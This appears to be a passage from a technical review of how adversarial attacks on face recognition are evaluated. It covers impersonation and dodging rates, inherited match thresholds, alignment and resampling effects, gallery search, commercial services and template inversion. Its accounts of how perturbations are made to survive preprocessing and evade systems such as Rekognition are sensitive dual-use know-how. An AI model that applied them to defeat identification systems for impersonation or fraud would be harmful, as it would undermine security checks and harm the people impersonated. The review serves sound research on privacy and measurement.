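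Kim and colleagues measured how impersonation success against Rekognition changes with the match threshold. Their baseline, a reproduction of an existing attack, succeeded on LFW 21.13% of the time at a threshold of 80, Amazon's default, and 9.27% at 90. At 99, the law-enforcement setting, their text gives a success rate of at most 0.60%, and their table gives 0.33% for LFW, or about 10 faces in 3,000. The same attack would therefore appear to be a moderate threat if tested at the default setting but almost no threat at the law-enforcement setting.

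Kim and colleagues' own attack succeeded 99.90% of the time at the default threshold of 80 and still succeeded 92.80% of the time at the strict threshold of 99. An intermediate version of the attack fell from 99.67% to 56.10%. The gap between the two versions therefore grew from 0.23 to 36.7 percentage points, so testing only at the default threshold would have made them look equally effective.

Rekognition also changes over time. The baseline's inventors originally reported success rates of 27.0% at a threshold of 80 and 13.9% at 90, both higher than in the reproduction. Kim and colleagues suspect that Amazon had updated its model in between, so a success rate against a commercial service should be reported with the date and, where possible, the model version.

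On one public recogniser, the baseline's success on LFW fell from 88.93% at an FAR of one in 10,000 to 63.97% at one in 100,000 and 0.57% at one in a million. Its images reached an average similarity of 0.33 with their targets, slightly above the one-in-100,000 threshold of 0.30 but far below the one-in-a-million threshold of 0.52. The sharp drop to 0.57% therefore depends heavily on the jump in the measured threshold. If label errors inflated the 0.52 estimate, 0.57% understates the danger of the baseline. The Rekognition results, which don't depend on that estimate, show the same kind of drop.

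### Why impersonation does not imply dodging

An ordinary image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so it cannot label an image as both the subject and the target. A face recogniser compares photographs one pair at a time, so one image can match both.

The geometry of embeddings allows one image to match both the subject and the target. Suppose their embeddings are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. An image whose embedding is halfway between them has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. That is above every threshold in the table, so the image would match both people even at an FAR of one in a million.

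Zhou and colleagues describe two boundaries an attacker must cross, one to enter the target's region and one to leave the subject's. An attacker who can inspect the recogniser can push an image across both. A surrogate model's boundaries differ slightly from the real recogniser's, so an image made using the surrogate may get just inside the target's region without leaving the subject's.

In one test on LFW, Zhou and colleagues used the recogniser MobileFace to make impersonation images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. On MobileFace itself, dodging also succeeded for 99.2% of the images. On recognisers that the attack had not used, impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average, but dodging succeeded only 18.2% of the time on FaceNet and 2.2% on IR152. The researchers then modified the attack to favour dodging, which raised the dodging rates to 32.5% on FaceNet and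 5.4% on IR152 and left the impersonation rate almost unchanged at 26.3%.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a criminal who gets in as someone else will not want the same image to identify them afterwards, so criminals may need both impersonation and dodging. A person protecting their privacy only needs to dodge, but many privacy papers report impersonation. Ahmadieh and Karimian introduce Adv-TGD as a response to the use of facial data without consent, and report an average success rate of 85.90%, which counts only matches with the target. The attack includes a step that pushes the image away from its subject, but the success rate doesn't measure whether that step worked. The software might still recognise the person in many of those images.

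### Photographs that fail to match without an attack

Strict thresholds reject many genuine pairs even without an attack. When researchers test dodging by comparing an altered photograph with a different picture of the same person, they can count these rejections as successful attacks. Kim and colleagues tested unaltered pairs at their estimated threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. The four recognisers missed 3% to 6% of genuine pairs on LFW, 40% to 47% on CFP-FP, which pairs front views with profiles, and 41% to 68% on AgeDB, which pairs photographs taken at different ages.

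A protection tool with a 70% dodging rate on AgeDB might therefore have had almost no effect. The fair measure is the increase over the failure rate for the same photographs before alteration. *ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022), which presents a fast dodging attack, reports both rates. Microsoft's face service missed 17% of the genuine pairs in the test before the attack and 97.9% after it.

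Comparing each altered photograph with its own original avoids the problem but leaves out the other photographs that a search would use. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran this test and a second one with between one and nine other photographs of each person, in which a dodge counted only if none of them matched. Because extra comparisons make a false match more likely, they calibrated a separate threshold for each number of photographs. Reusing the one-to-one threshold would have let the FAR rise above 1% and made dodging look harder than it was.

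### Searching a gallery

A one-to-one success rate can't show whether a search would find someone. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) uses rank-*k* accuracy, the share of probes (new photographs to identify) for which the right person appears among the *k* closest gallery images. Rank-1 accuracy counts only the top result, while rank-50 accuracy better reflects police work, where investigators often compile a list of suspects.

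Cherepanova and colleagues tested the protection tools LowKey and Fawkes on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs of 530 people, together with a million photographs of strangers. They removed near-duplicates so that a probe could not match only because the gallery held almost the same picture. They altered every gallery photograph of 100 people and searched with unaltered probes. They left out the photographs of strangers when testing Microsoft's service.

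| Gallery photographs | Amazon, rank-1 accuracy | Amazon, rank-50 accuracy | Microsoft, rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes lowered Amazon's rank-1 accuracy by 16.2 percentage points but its rank-50 accuracy by only 0.5. When Fawkes kept the right person out of first place, that person was usually still among the 50 closest results. LowKey worked by both measures, at least against the 2021 versions of the services.

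Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the original Fawkes study for testing commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images and reporting only rank-1 results. Real galleries are much bigger. ROC cites a NIST search test with 1.6 million people, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, cites one with 12 million.

However, a small gallery usually makes hiding harder, because fewer strangers can outrank the right person. In the invented example above, about 0.018% of strangers score higher than 0.25. Suppose a protected photograph scores 0.25 against a probe of its subject. In a gallery with 50 strangers, the subject would come first 99% of the time. With a million strangers, about 180 would score higher, and the subject would not appear in a list of the top 50 matches.

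The small gallery was unrealistic, but it probably didn't inflate Fawkes's results. Cherepanova and colleagues also criticise Fawkes for assuming that the operator trains a model on each person's photographs, whereas most strong systems use a ready-trained recogniser. This may explain more, but not everything, because Microsoft's service did update its model on the gallery and still recognised 74.2% of the probes.

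NIST (2021) writes the miss rate of a search as FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), where *N* is the number of people enrolled, *R* the number of candidates examined and *T* the threshold. *T* is 0 for an investigation and positive for unattended identification. A claim that a photograph is hard to find needs all three numbers. Hussain and colleagues, for example, reduced Amazon's rank-1 accuracy from 82% to 16.4% in a gallery of 500 people. They altered the probes but not the gallery, which suits someone evading a camera better than someone protecting pictures already online.

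### Area under the curve and equal error rate

Some researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of genuine pairs accepted against the FAR at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

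The AUC gives equal weight to every FAR from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1%, where strict systems operate, makes up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis. The AUC can also make an attack look mild. In one of Hussain and colleagues' tests, on a recogniser not used to prepare the attack, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, while rank-1 accuracy in galleries of 100 people fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. On the recogniser used to prepare the attack, the AUC fell to 0.03, which means that altered photographs almost always scored as less similar to their subjects than strangers' photographs did. An operator might be able to detect the attack from such unusually low scores.

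Hussain and colleagues used clean photographs to set their thresholds at the equal error rate, where a system accepts impostor pairs at the same rate as it rejects genuine ones. Their recognisers were 93% to 95% accurate at these thresholds, which implies an FAR of roughly 5% to 7%, even more lenient than the usual 1%.

Accuracy over an equal mix of genuine and impostor pairs is also easy to misread. In the test of Microsoft's service, which used the default threshold, accuracy fell from 91% to 50.1%, about the same as random guessing, because the service rejected almost every pair. It still rejected about 98% of impostor pairs but accepted only 2.1% of genuine ones.

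## How alignment and inherited thresholds change published protection rates

Some published tests report that more than 90% of altered photographs escape recognition. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues argued that such tests err by giving the recogniser a picture that a working system would never produce, and by applying match thresholds that suit a different kind of picture. The two errors affect dodging and impersonation differently.

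### What thirteen methods feed to the recogniser

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the code where it had been released. Only one, TIP-IM, both detects and aligns the face before scoring it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) designed TIP-IM, in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, to hide a face by pushing its embedding towards other people's. Seven methods shrink the whole photograph, background included, to the recogniser's input size. Four crop to the detector's box without aligning the face, and one has no documented preprocessing. Three of the thirteen have no released evaluation script, so their classification is less certain.

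The code for one method, CLIP2Protect, scores a cropped picture but saves the uncropped one for the user. Another method's code crops the face when testing impersonation but uses the whole photograph when testing dodging, so its two success rates are measured on different inputs.

Published results for the same method can therefore disagree. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced AMT-GAN, which hides a face under make-up copied from a reference picture. On CelebA-HQ, it reported impersonation rates of 35.1% on the recogniser IR152 and 77.0% on IRSE50. A 2025 paper on another method, Adv-CPG, reports 12.1% and 53.3% for AMT-GAN on the same collection with the same nominal thresholds. *DiffAM* (2024), which presents a newer make-up method, gives the same figures as Hu and colleagues to the second decimal, even for unaltered photographs. These figures were probably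 copied from the 2022 paper, so they don't independently confirm its results.

### The same files through two front ends

Parlayıcı and colleagues compared two front ends on the same protected files. One shrank the whole 256 × 256 photograph. The other detected five landmarks, aligned the face and cropped it. They calibrated a separate threshold for each front end at a false-accept rate (FAR) of 1%, and counted a dodge when the protected photograph no longer matched its original. They averaged each result over the four recognisers in their transfer test.

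| Attack | FFHQ photographs | Dodging rate, whole image | Dodging rate, aligned crop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1,000 | 54.8% | 24.4% | −30.5 |
| Attack with an even budget | 300 | 89.7% | 72.5% | −17.2 |
| Budget-allocating attack | 1,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% | −6.9 |
| TIP-IM | 300 | 17.8% | 42.9% | +25.2 |

(The changes come from unrounded rates.)

MI-FGSM is a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method that carries some of each step's direction into the next. Its budget is 16 out of 255. The budget-allocating attack uses a neural network to decide how much each pixel may change, and concentrates the changes on the face.

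Parlayıcı and colleagues invented the budget-allocating attack, which has the highest score in both columns. They used it unmodified, and their correction lowers its score. The strongest evidence for the input error comes from MI-FGSM, which other researchers published in 2018, but the size of the loss depends on how the attack was prepared. In the main set, one surrogate received pixel values scaled for a different kind of model. When Parlayıcı and colleagues regenerated the attack with the correct scaling, the share of protection it lost fell from 56% to 36%.

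TIP-IM prepares its changes on aligned crops, so the researchers predicted before running it that it would do better on such crops, and it did on all four recognisers. Compared with three other attacks, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole images. On aligned crops it scored 42.9%, ahead of MI-FGSM at 38.3% but behind the other two attacks at 46.8% and 64.3%. TIP-IM also had a smaller perturbation budget, 12 out of 255 instead of 16. The usual test on aligned crops can therefore rank methods wrongly as well as inflate their scores.

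Alignment also lowers protection rates when each protected photograph is compared with other photographs of the same person instead of its own original. For 142 people from CelebA-HQ, alignment lowered MI-FGSM's rate by 37.5 points against the originals and 27.5 against other photographs. The budget-allocating attack lost 8.0 and 4.0 points. The 4.0 is a lower bound, because every whole image had dodged successfully and the rate did not measure how far each was from the threshold. At an FAR of 10%, where dodging is harder, the loss against other photographs was 11.1 points.

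The result also does not depend on the researchers' own alignment code. They prepared MI-FGSM images from another 300 photographs and scored them on three newer recognisers, using the complete pipeline of the public library InsightFace. The dodging rate was 38 to 55 percentage points lower than on whole images. The researchers had expected the rate for unaligned box crops to fall between those for whole images and aligned crops, but box cropping lowered it about as much as alignment did on two recognisers and more on the third. On that third recogniser, 74.7% of whole images dodged, compared with 20% to 24% of aligned crops and 10% of box crops.

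### Why resampling causes most of the loss

The aligned crop excludes 39% of the photograph, so the obvious explanation is that it cuts off part of the perturbation. To test this, Parlayıcı and colleagues changed the front end one step at a time on 300 photographs and measured how many percentage points each step changed the dodging rate.

| Step added | Budget-allocating attack | Attack with an even budget | MI-FGSM |
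|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the area outside the crop | −0.4 | −3.6 | −4.7 |
| Resample the face at the aligned scale | −9.5 | −17.8 | −26.6 |
| Rotate the face upright | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Detect landmarks on the protected image | +3.8 | +4.4 | +1.8 |
| Total | −6.6 | −17.3 | −30.9 |

Cropping reduces protection only slightly, even for MI-FGSM, which places about 38% of its perturbation energy (the sum of the squared pixel changes) outside the crop. Resampling causes most of the loss, and its share is by far the largest for all three attacks. The exact shares could change if the steps came in a different order, and each step includes a new threshold calibration.

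Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 112 means sampling each row at 112 positions, about 2.3 pixels apart. The aligned crop shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to the same 112 pixels, so its sampling positions are only about 1.8 pixels apart. This makes the face 1.28 times larger when it reaches the recogniser. It also samples the perturbation at different positions, where an attack prepared on the shrunken full photograph has never been tested.

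Two experiments separated the effects of position and scale. In the first, the scale and crop stayed fixed while every reading position moved by half an output pixel, or about 1.1 pixels of the photograph. On IR152, MI-FGSM's dodging rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 points on any recogniser. MI-FGSM's changes vary sharply from one pixel to the next, so a small shift gives the recogniser quite different values. Creating the perturbation at 64 × 64 and then enlarging it made it smoother, which reduced the average loss from the half-pixel shift from 30.0 to 1.2 points.

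The second experiment varied the size of the face. On IR152, the budget-allocating attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the scale matched the one it was prepared for, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger and 52.3% at 1.47 times. MI-FGSM lost protection for a different reason. Most of it was already gone at the matching scale, because the reading positions had moved.

An attack can also seem to transfer better than it does when recognisers sample a photograph at the same positions. Three of the four recognisers take 112 × 112 inputs and sample a whole photograph at the same positions, while FaceNet takes 160 × 160 inputs. Forcing FaceNet to use the 112-pixel grid in the whole-image test increased MI-FGSM's loss after alignment from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Part of MI-FGSM's apparent success against unfamiliar recognisers therefore came from the grid they shared with the surrogates.

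A perturbation can survive alignment if the attacker accounts for alignment when optimising it. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran half of the optimisation steps through an aligned crop and half through the whole image, shifting the landmarks slightly at random. On aligned crops, the success rate of MI-FGSM rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and that of the budget-allocating attack rose from 86.0% to 98.2%. Random rescaling alone produced about half of the budget-allocating attack's gain. Cherepanova and colleagues had already optimised LowKey through detection and alignment in 2021, but the later methods in the survey were not optimised this way.

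### Changing the detector

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier part of the front end. They took 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people and prepared three attacks (LowKey, TIP-IM and a momentum method like MI-FGSM) using seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The attacker had full access to the recogniser, so only the preprocessing was unfamiliar. The photographs were already aligned, and the researchers did not study alignment.

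When the attack and the recognition system used the same face detector, at least 99% of images dodged recognition. When the detectors differed, the rate could fall to 22%, as it did for LowKey images prepared with MediaPipe and tested with OpenCV's detector. Other mismatches made almost no difference. Images prepared with MTCNN still dodged recognition 98% to 99% of the time when the system used RetinaFace, which crops faces in much the same way.

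In one check, Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace in their aligned test, and MI-FGSM's success rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. They attribute this stability to alignment, which moves the landmarks to the same template whichever detector finds them. But Croft and colleagues' findings suggest that these two detectors would have given similar results anyway, so OpenCV's detector would be a harder test.

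The two studies also report seemingly opposite effects when a perturbation misleads the detector. In Croft and colleagues' study, running the detector again on the altered photograph moved its box slightly and weakened the attack, raising the average similarity between LowKey images and their originals from −0.58 to −0.30. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' step-by-step test, moving the landmarks by an average of 2.56 pixels made dodging easier. The likely reason is that Croft and colleagues' attacks were tuned to the original crop, so moving the box misaligned them. The attacks in the step-by-step test were tuned to the whole image and did not depend on a particular crop, while the poor alignment made the face harder to recognise.

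Changing the resizing method had little effect in Croft and colleagues' study, with one exception. When they prepared the momentum attack with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels, and scored it with any other method, the images had a similarity of 0.99 to their originals, so the attack had almost no effect. This would fit a perturbation confined to the few pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing copies. However, the attack had largely failed even when both steps used nearest-neighbour resizing, with a similarity of 0.87.

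### Thresholds copied since 2021

The second error comes from four match thresholds. In July 2021, the code for a method called Adv-Makeup included one for each of the four common recognisers, labelled as giving an FAR of 1%. Nine later methods in the survey use the same thresholds, and the code for seven of those methods repeats them to six decimal places. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no paper that explains how the thresholds were calculated. They measured the FAR that each one produces on 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs.

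| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Calibrated threshold, whole image | FAR at inherited threshold, whole image | FAR at inherited threshold, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

The inherited thresholds roughly suit aligned crops but are too low for whole images. Whole photographs of different people share framing and background, which makes their embeddings more similar, so more pairs pass the threshold. On CelebA-HQ, the inherited thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of pairs of different people on whole images and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops. Box crops also need their own calibration, because thresholds calibrated for aligned faces accepted 2.6% to 8.9% of box-crop pairs on three newer recognisers.

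A sign of the problem appeared in 2022, when Hu and colleagues reported that unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs already matched the impersonation target 1.08% of the time on FaceNet, 3.80% on IR152, 7.29% on IRSE50 and 12.68% on MobileFace. If the FAR were really 1%, all four rates should be near 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues' whole-image measurements on CelebA-HQ put the recognisers in the same order. As with DiffAttack, shared targets could also explain some of the matches Hu and colleagues reported.

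The low thresholds understate dodging success and overstate impersonation success. With the inherited thresholds, alignment appeared to reduce MI-FGSM's dodging success by 19.3 points, but after calibration the reduction was 30.5 points. For impersonation, the researchers ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM themselves. On whole images, calibration lowered AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

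Calibration also removed the apparent effect of alignment on impersonation. When the researchers aligned AMT-GAN's images, it lost 12.8 points at the inherited thresholds but 1.3 at calibrated thresholds, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 1.5. DiffAM went from an apparent loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 8.1, almost all of it on MobileFace. The study therefore shows an input error only for dodging. Most papers in this field give their main results for impersonation, so the large losses in the dodging tests can't be subtracted from those rates.

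### The missing success of DiffAM

The reproductions started from lower scores, so the rates of 14.1% and 14.7% are not corrected versions of the published results either. Hu and colleagues' four CelebA-HQ rates for AMT-GAN average 44.9%, compared with the 30.2% that Parlayıcı and colleagues obtained with the same thresholds. The Adv-CPG paper's figures for AMT-GAN average 29.6%, much closer to the reproduction.

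The gap for DiffAM is larger. *DiffAM* reports an average protection rate of 75.79% on CelebA-HQ, while the reproduction reached 31.6%. The discrepancy must arise when the software generates the images, not in the scoring, because DiffAM's own evaluation code gave an average of 30.8% on the same images.

The choice of make-up was one possible cause of the gap. The published figure averages over five reference pictures, while the released software uses one by default. Parlayıcı and colleagues tried all five pictures listed with the software on one target person. The average rose from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closed only 15% of the gap. Averages for individual pictures ranged from 33.8% to 52.8%. *DiffAM* reports a much narrower range, 76.0% to 79.1%, and concludes that the style hardly matters. At least three of the reference pictures appear in both tests. Parlayıcı and colleagues also used 100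 photographs for every target, whereas the original test divided 1,000 among four targets. Until someone explains the difference, neither 75.79% nor 31.6% is a reliable estimate of how well DiffAM works.

### The paired cosine shift

A difference between two success rates is a poor measure of how much the front end matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 on both front ends, and alignment raises the similarity between each protected photograph and its original by 0.10. A photograph that goes from 0.15 to 0.25 stops dodging, one that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 still dodges, and one that goes from 0.40 to 0.50 fails to dodge in either case. Only the first photograph changes the success rate, even though alignment raised the similarity equally for all three.

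Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore derived a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. For a front end *P* with threshold *τ<sub>P</sub>*, let cos<sub>*P*</sub> be the similarity between a protected photograph and its original. The margin by which the photograph dodges is

$$m_P=\tau_P-\cos_P$$

which is positive when it dodges successfully. Moving from the whole image to the aligned crop changes the margin by

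$$\Delta m=(\tau_{\mathrm{aligned}}-\tau_{\mathrm{whole}})-(\cos_{\mathrm{aligned}}-\cos_{\mathrm{whole}})$$

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself on both front ends, so its margin changes by exactly *τ*<sub>aligned</sub> − *τ*<sub>whole</sub>. That part has nothing to do with the protection. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift:

$$\Delta\cos=\cos_{\mathrm{whole}}-\cos_{\mathrm{aligned}}$$

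A negative value means the protected photograph looks more like its original after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection. The researchers compared this measure with the change in success rate by running MI-FGSM on 300 photographs at six perturbation budgets.

| Budget (out of 255) | Dodging rate, whole image | Change after alignment, in points | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
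| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The largest change in success rate is 8.2 times the smallest, while the largest cosine shift is only 1.34 times the smallest. At a budget of 8, almost no photograph dodged even before alignment, so alignment could barely lower the success rate. At 32, most photographs were so far below the threshold that alignment didn't bring them back over it. A researcher would conclude that alignment hardly matters if they tested only at 32, but that it matters a lot if they tested only at 16.

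The paired cosine shift alone can't show how many people a tool protects, because that also depends on the threshold and on the similarity scores the recogniser gives to pairs of different people's faces. In Croft and colleagues' results, LowKey images prepared with MTCNN had an average similarity to their originals of 0.39 under OpenCV's detector and 0.56 under Dlib's. Although the images were more similar to their originals under Dlib, 96% of them dodged recognition, compared with 66% under OpenCV, because each detector had its own threshold.

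The shift does not depend on a threshold, but it does depend on other choices a researcher makes, including how the attack is prepared. For MI-FGSM at a budget of 16, the shift was −0.109 in the main set and −0.046 in a regenerated set, both measured with landmarks from the unaltered photographs.

Unlike the other three recognisers, MobileFace had a positive shift in five of six combinations of attack and photograph collection, so the whole-image test understated the protection in those cases. MobileFace gives unusually high similarity scores to whole photographs of different people, which may leave an attack less room to lower the score on whole images. Adjusting for these high scores removed about half of the anomaly in these tests, but only 15% of it for attacks prepared through alignment.

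The anomaly affects the study's comparison of older and newer recognisers. On three newer recognisers that no attack had used as a surrogate, alignment cut MI-FGSM's success from 40.9% to 1.9% and the budget-allocating attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that the cosine shifts for the two attacks were respectively 2.2 and 10.7 times as large as on the four older recognisers. The second ratio is high because MobileFace's positive shift nearly cancels the shifts of the other three older recognisers. Without MobileFace, the budget-allocating attack's shift is −0.063 on the older recognisers and −0.142 on the newer ones, so the error is still larger there, but only by a factor of about 2.3.

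### Laboratory and commercial results

Commercial services detect and align faces internally, so their results can indicate which laboratory test is more realistic. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent about 100 protected photographs per attack to Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition and compared the dodging rates with their results on IR152.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole image | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ | Rekognition, threshold 80 |
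|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM prepared through alignment | 76% | 65% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Budget-allocating attack prepared through alignment | 99% | 99% | 88.9% | 74% |

The whole-image test differed from the Face++ result by an average of 31.7 points, and the aligned test by 7.2. For Amazon's Rekognition, the average errors were 48.2 and 23.8 points. Even the aligned test predicted that the budget-allocating attack would hide 72% of photographs, but only 18% evaded Rekognition. Alignment makes the input realistic, but IR152 may still be easier to fool than Rekognition.

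The near-perfect agreement for MI-FGSM on Face++ is partly luck, since the 95% interval around 13.1% runs from 7.1% to 20.2%. The Face++ threshold is also imprecise. The researchers set it at an FAR of 1% using 300 pairs of different people, so only about three pairs determined it. On Rekognition, no such pair scored above 10 out of 100, so every threshold from 10 to 90 was compatible with an FAR of 1%. Across that range, the budget-allocating attack's success varied from 7% to 32%. Comparisons between versions of an attack are more reliable because they use the same photographs. Preparing the attack through alignment improved it on Face++ and at every Rekognition threshold from 10 to 90.

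Earlier papers often reported results from commercial systems in forms that are hard to compare with laboratory rates. Hu and colleagues gave AMT-GAN's average confidence score on Face++ as 64.58, compared with 61.99 for TIP-IM. An average doesn't show how many photographs passed the match threshold. *DiffAM* also reports confidence scores, from 100 photographs in each of two collections. Yang and colleagues tested TIP-IM on a Tencent face search with 20 photographs. Before the photographs were altered, the search ranked the right person first for all 20. Afterwards, it ranked one of the intended decoys first for 6 and in the top five for 16. Those counts don't show how often the right person was still in the top five.

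LowKey shows that laboratory and commercial results can agree closely. Cherepanova and colleagues prepared LowKey's image changes using four recognisers, then tested them on four others. The right person appeared among the 50 closest results in 2.4% to 4.2% of these searches, compared with 2.4% on Amazon's service. Fawkes failed in both tests. The right person appeared in the top 50 in about 97% of laboratory searches, slightly more often than on Amazon.

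## Measuring whether a reconstructed face shows the right person

Dodging and impersonation tests start from a real photograph, so the researcher knows whose face is in it. An inversion attack produces a new face, and the researcher has to determine whether it looks like the right person. Most studies use a recogniser or a classifier to check this, so their success rates depend on the comparison photograph, the model that computes the score and the score required for a match.

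### The same photograph or another one

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, reported two tests that studies of template inversion still use. Let *x* be the photograph behind the leaked template, *x̂* the face the attacker reconstructs from that template, *x′* a different photograph of the same person, *f* the recogniser that does the scoring and *τ* its match threshold. A reconstruction passes the type-I test if

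$$\cos(f(\hat{x}),f(x))>\tau$$

and the type-II test if

$$\cos(f(\hat{x}),f(x'))>\tau$$

The type-I test corresponds to an attacker who logs in to the system that leaked the template. The type-II test corresponds to one who attacks a system where the person enrolled with another picture, or who searches for the person's other photographs. Passing the type-II test is also better evidence that the face is recognisable as that person.

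Type II is harder because the reconstruction differs from *x*, which itself differs from *x′* in pose, lighting or age. Suppose the reconstruction has a similarity of 0.8 to *x*, and *x* has a similarity of 0.6 to *x′*. If the reconstruction's error is unrelated to *x′*, its similarity to *x′* is about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Mai and colleagues' threshold on LFW was 0.51 at a false-accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, so this face would pass type I and fail type II.

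At that threshold, 95.20% of their LFW reconstructions passed type I and 58.05% passed type II. On the FRGC collection, the rates were 73.76% and 38.39%. The gap between the two types was much smaller when Mai and colleagues used the reconstructions to search the posed photographs of FERET, with no match threshold. The right person came first in 96.58% of type-I searches and 92.84% of type-II searches.

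The recogniser *f* in the equations can be either the one whose template leaked or one that the attacker never used. *LBFTI* reports all four combinations for its own method and for older ones, including Adv-StyleGAN3, a 2023 attack built on a ready-made face generator. The rates below are for ArcFace templates at an FAR of 0.1%, with ElasticFace as the recogniser that the attacker never used.

| Method and collection | ArcFace, type I | ArcFace, type II | ElasticFace, type I | ElasticFace, type II |
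|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3, LFW | 99.8% | 69.8% | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| LBFTI, LFW | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Adv-StyleGAN3, AgeDB | 98.7% | 23.9% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

A paper on Adv-StyleGAN3 could thus report a success rate of either 99.8% or 35.4% for the same LFW images. The first column doesn't distinguish the two methods, although one is far better by every other test. The newer method also has difficulty with AgeDB, where photographs of a person may be decades apart, with ElasticFace rates of 85.7% for type I and 24.9% for type II.

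### How high the score has to be

Studies of template inversion commonly use an FAR of 0.1%. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) does too. Its attack trains a single linear layer to convert leaked embeddings into embeddings that Arc2Face, a generator trained on 42 million face images, can take as input. The paper treats the system that leaked the template and the system under attack as separate, so it names both recognisers for each success rate.

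George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, used a much more lenient rule. They tested whether general image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which companies use to find similar pictures, also store enough identity information to rebuild a face. They ran four inversion attacks on ArcFace and on four general encoders, then compared each reconstruction with the photograph behind the embedding, which is a type-I test. They scored the reconstructions with ArcFace and AdaFace, using thresholds of 0.1051 and 0.1111 respectively, both derived from the equal error rate.

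Those thresholds are well below the 0.14 to 0.19 that Kim and colleagues measured for four public recognisers at an FAR of 1%. In the earlier invented example, where strangers' similarities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, thresholds of 0.1051 and 0.1111 would accept 6.7% and 5.6% of strangers. George and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 9% for the general encoders. A randomly chosen face might succeed as often, so these rates are compatible with no identity leak. They are also weak evidence about the remedy in the same study, a projection that removes identity from embeddings. The projection barely changed the inversion rates, but those rates may already have been at chance level.

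For ArcFace templates, success ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the attack. These rates are far above any plausible match rate for strangers, but they would fall by an unknown amount at an FAR of 0.1%. The study's stated rule is that the scoring recogniser must differ from the one under attack, but its published rates average the results from ArcFace and AdaFace. ArcFace therefore seems to have supplied half of the score for attacks on its own templates. An average of 67% could mean 100% on ArcFace and only 34% on AdaFace.

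### Why the attacked recogniser is a poor judge

Scoring a reconstructed face with the attacked recogniser is the right way to test whether the image will unlock that system, but it is a circular test of resemblance because the attack works by raising that same score.

Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) developed an attack that builds a face out of soft-edged blobs. At each step, the program adds random blobs to the current picture, sends the candidates to ArcFace and keeps the one whose embedding best matches the leaked template. It keeps going until the similarity on ArcFace is around 0.9, which takes about 300,000 queries, whether or not the picture looks like the person. The researchers therefore added FaceNet as an "independent critic", a recogniser with a different architecture that the attack had never queried. They compared their images with those from a retrained version of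 Mai and colleagues' network, NbNet.

| Method, 100 LFW faces | Average similarity on ArcFace (attacked) | Average similarity on FaceNet (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Blob attack | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| NbNet | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The blob attack still leads on FaceNet, but by 0.11 instead of 0.65. Neither column gives a success rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues used a FaceNet threshold of 0.467 for aligned faces, at an FAR of 1%. If that threshold applies here, the average image from the blob attack falls just short of a match, even at this lenient setting. The attack did equally well on people in ArcFace's training data, with averages of 0.89 and 0.42.

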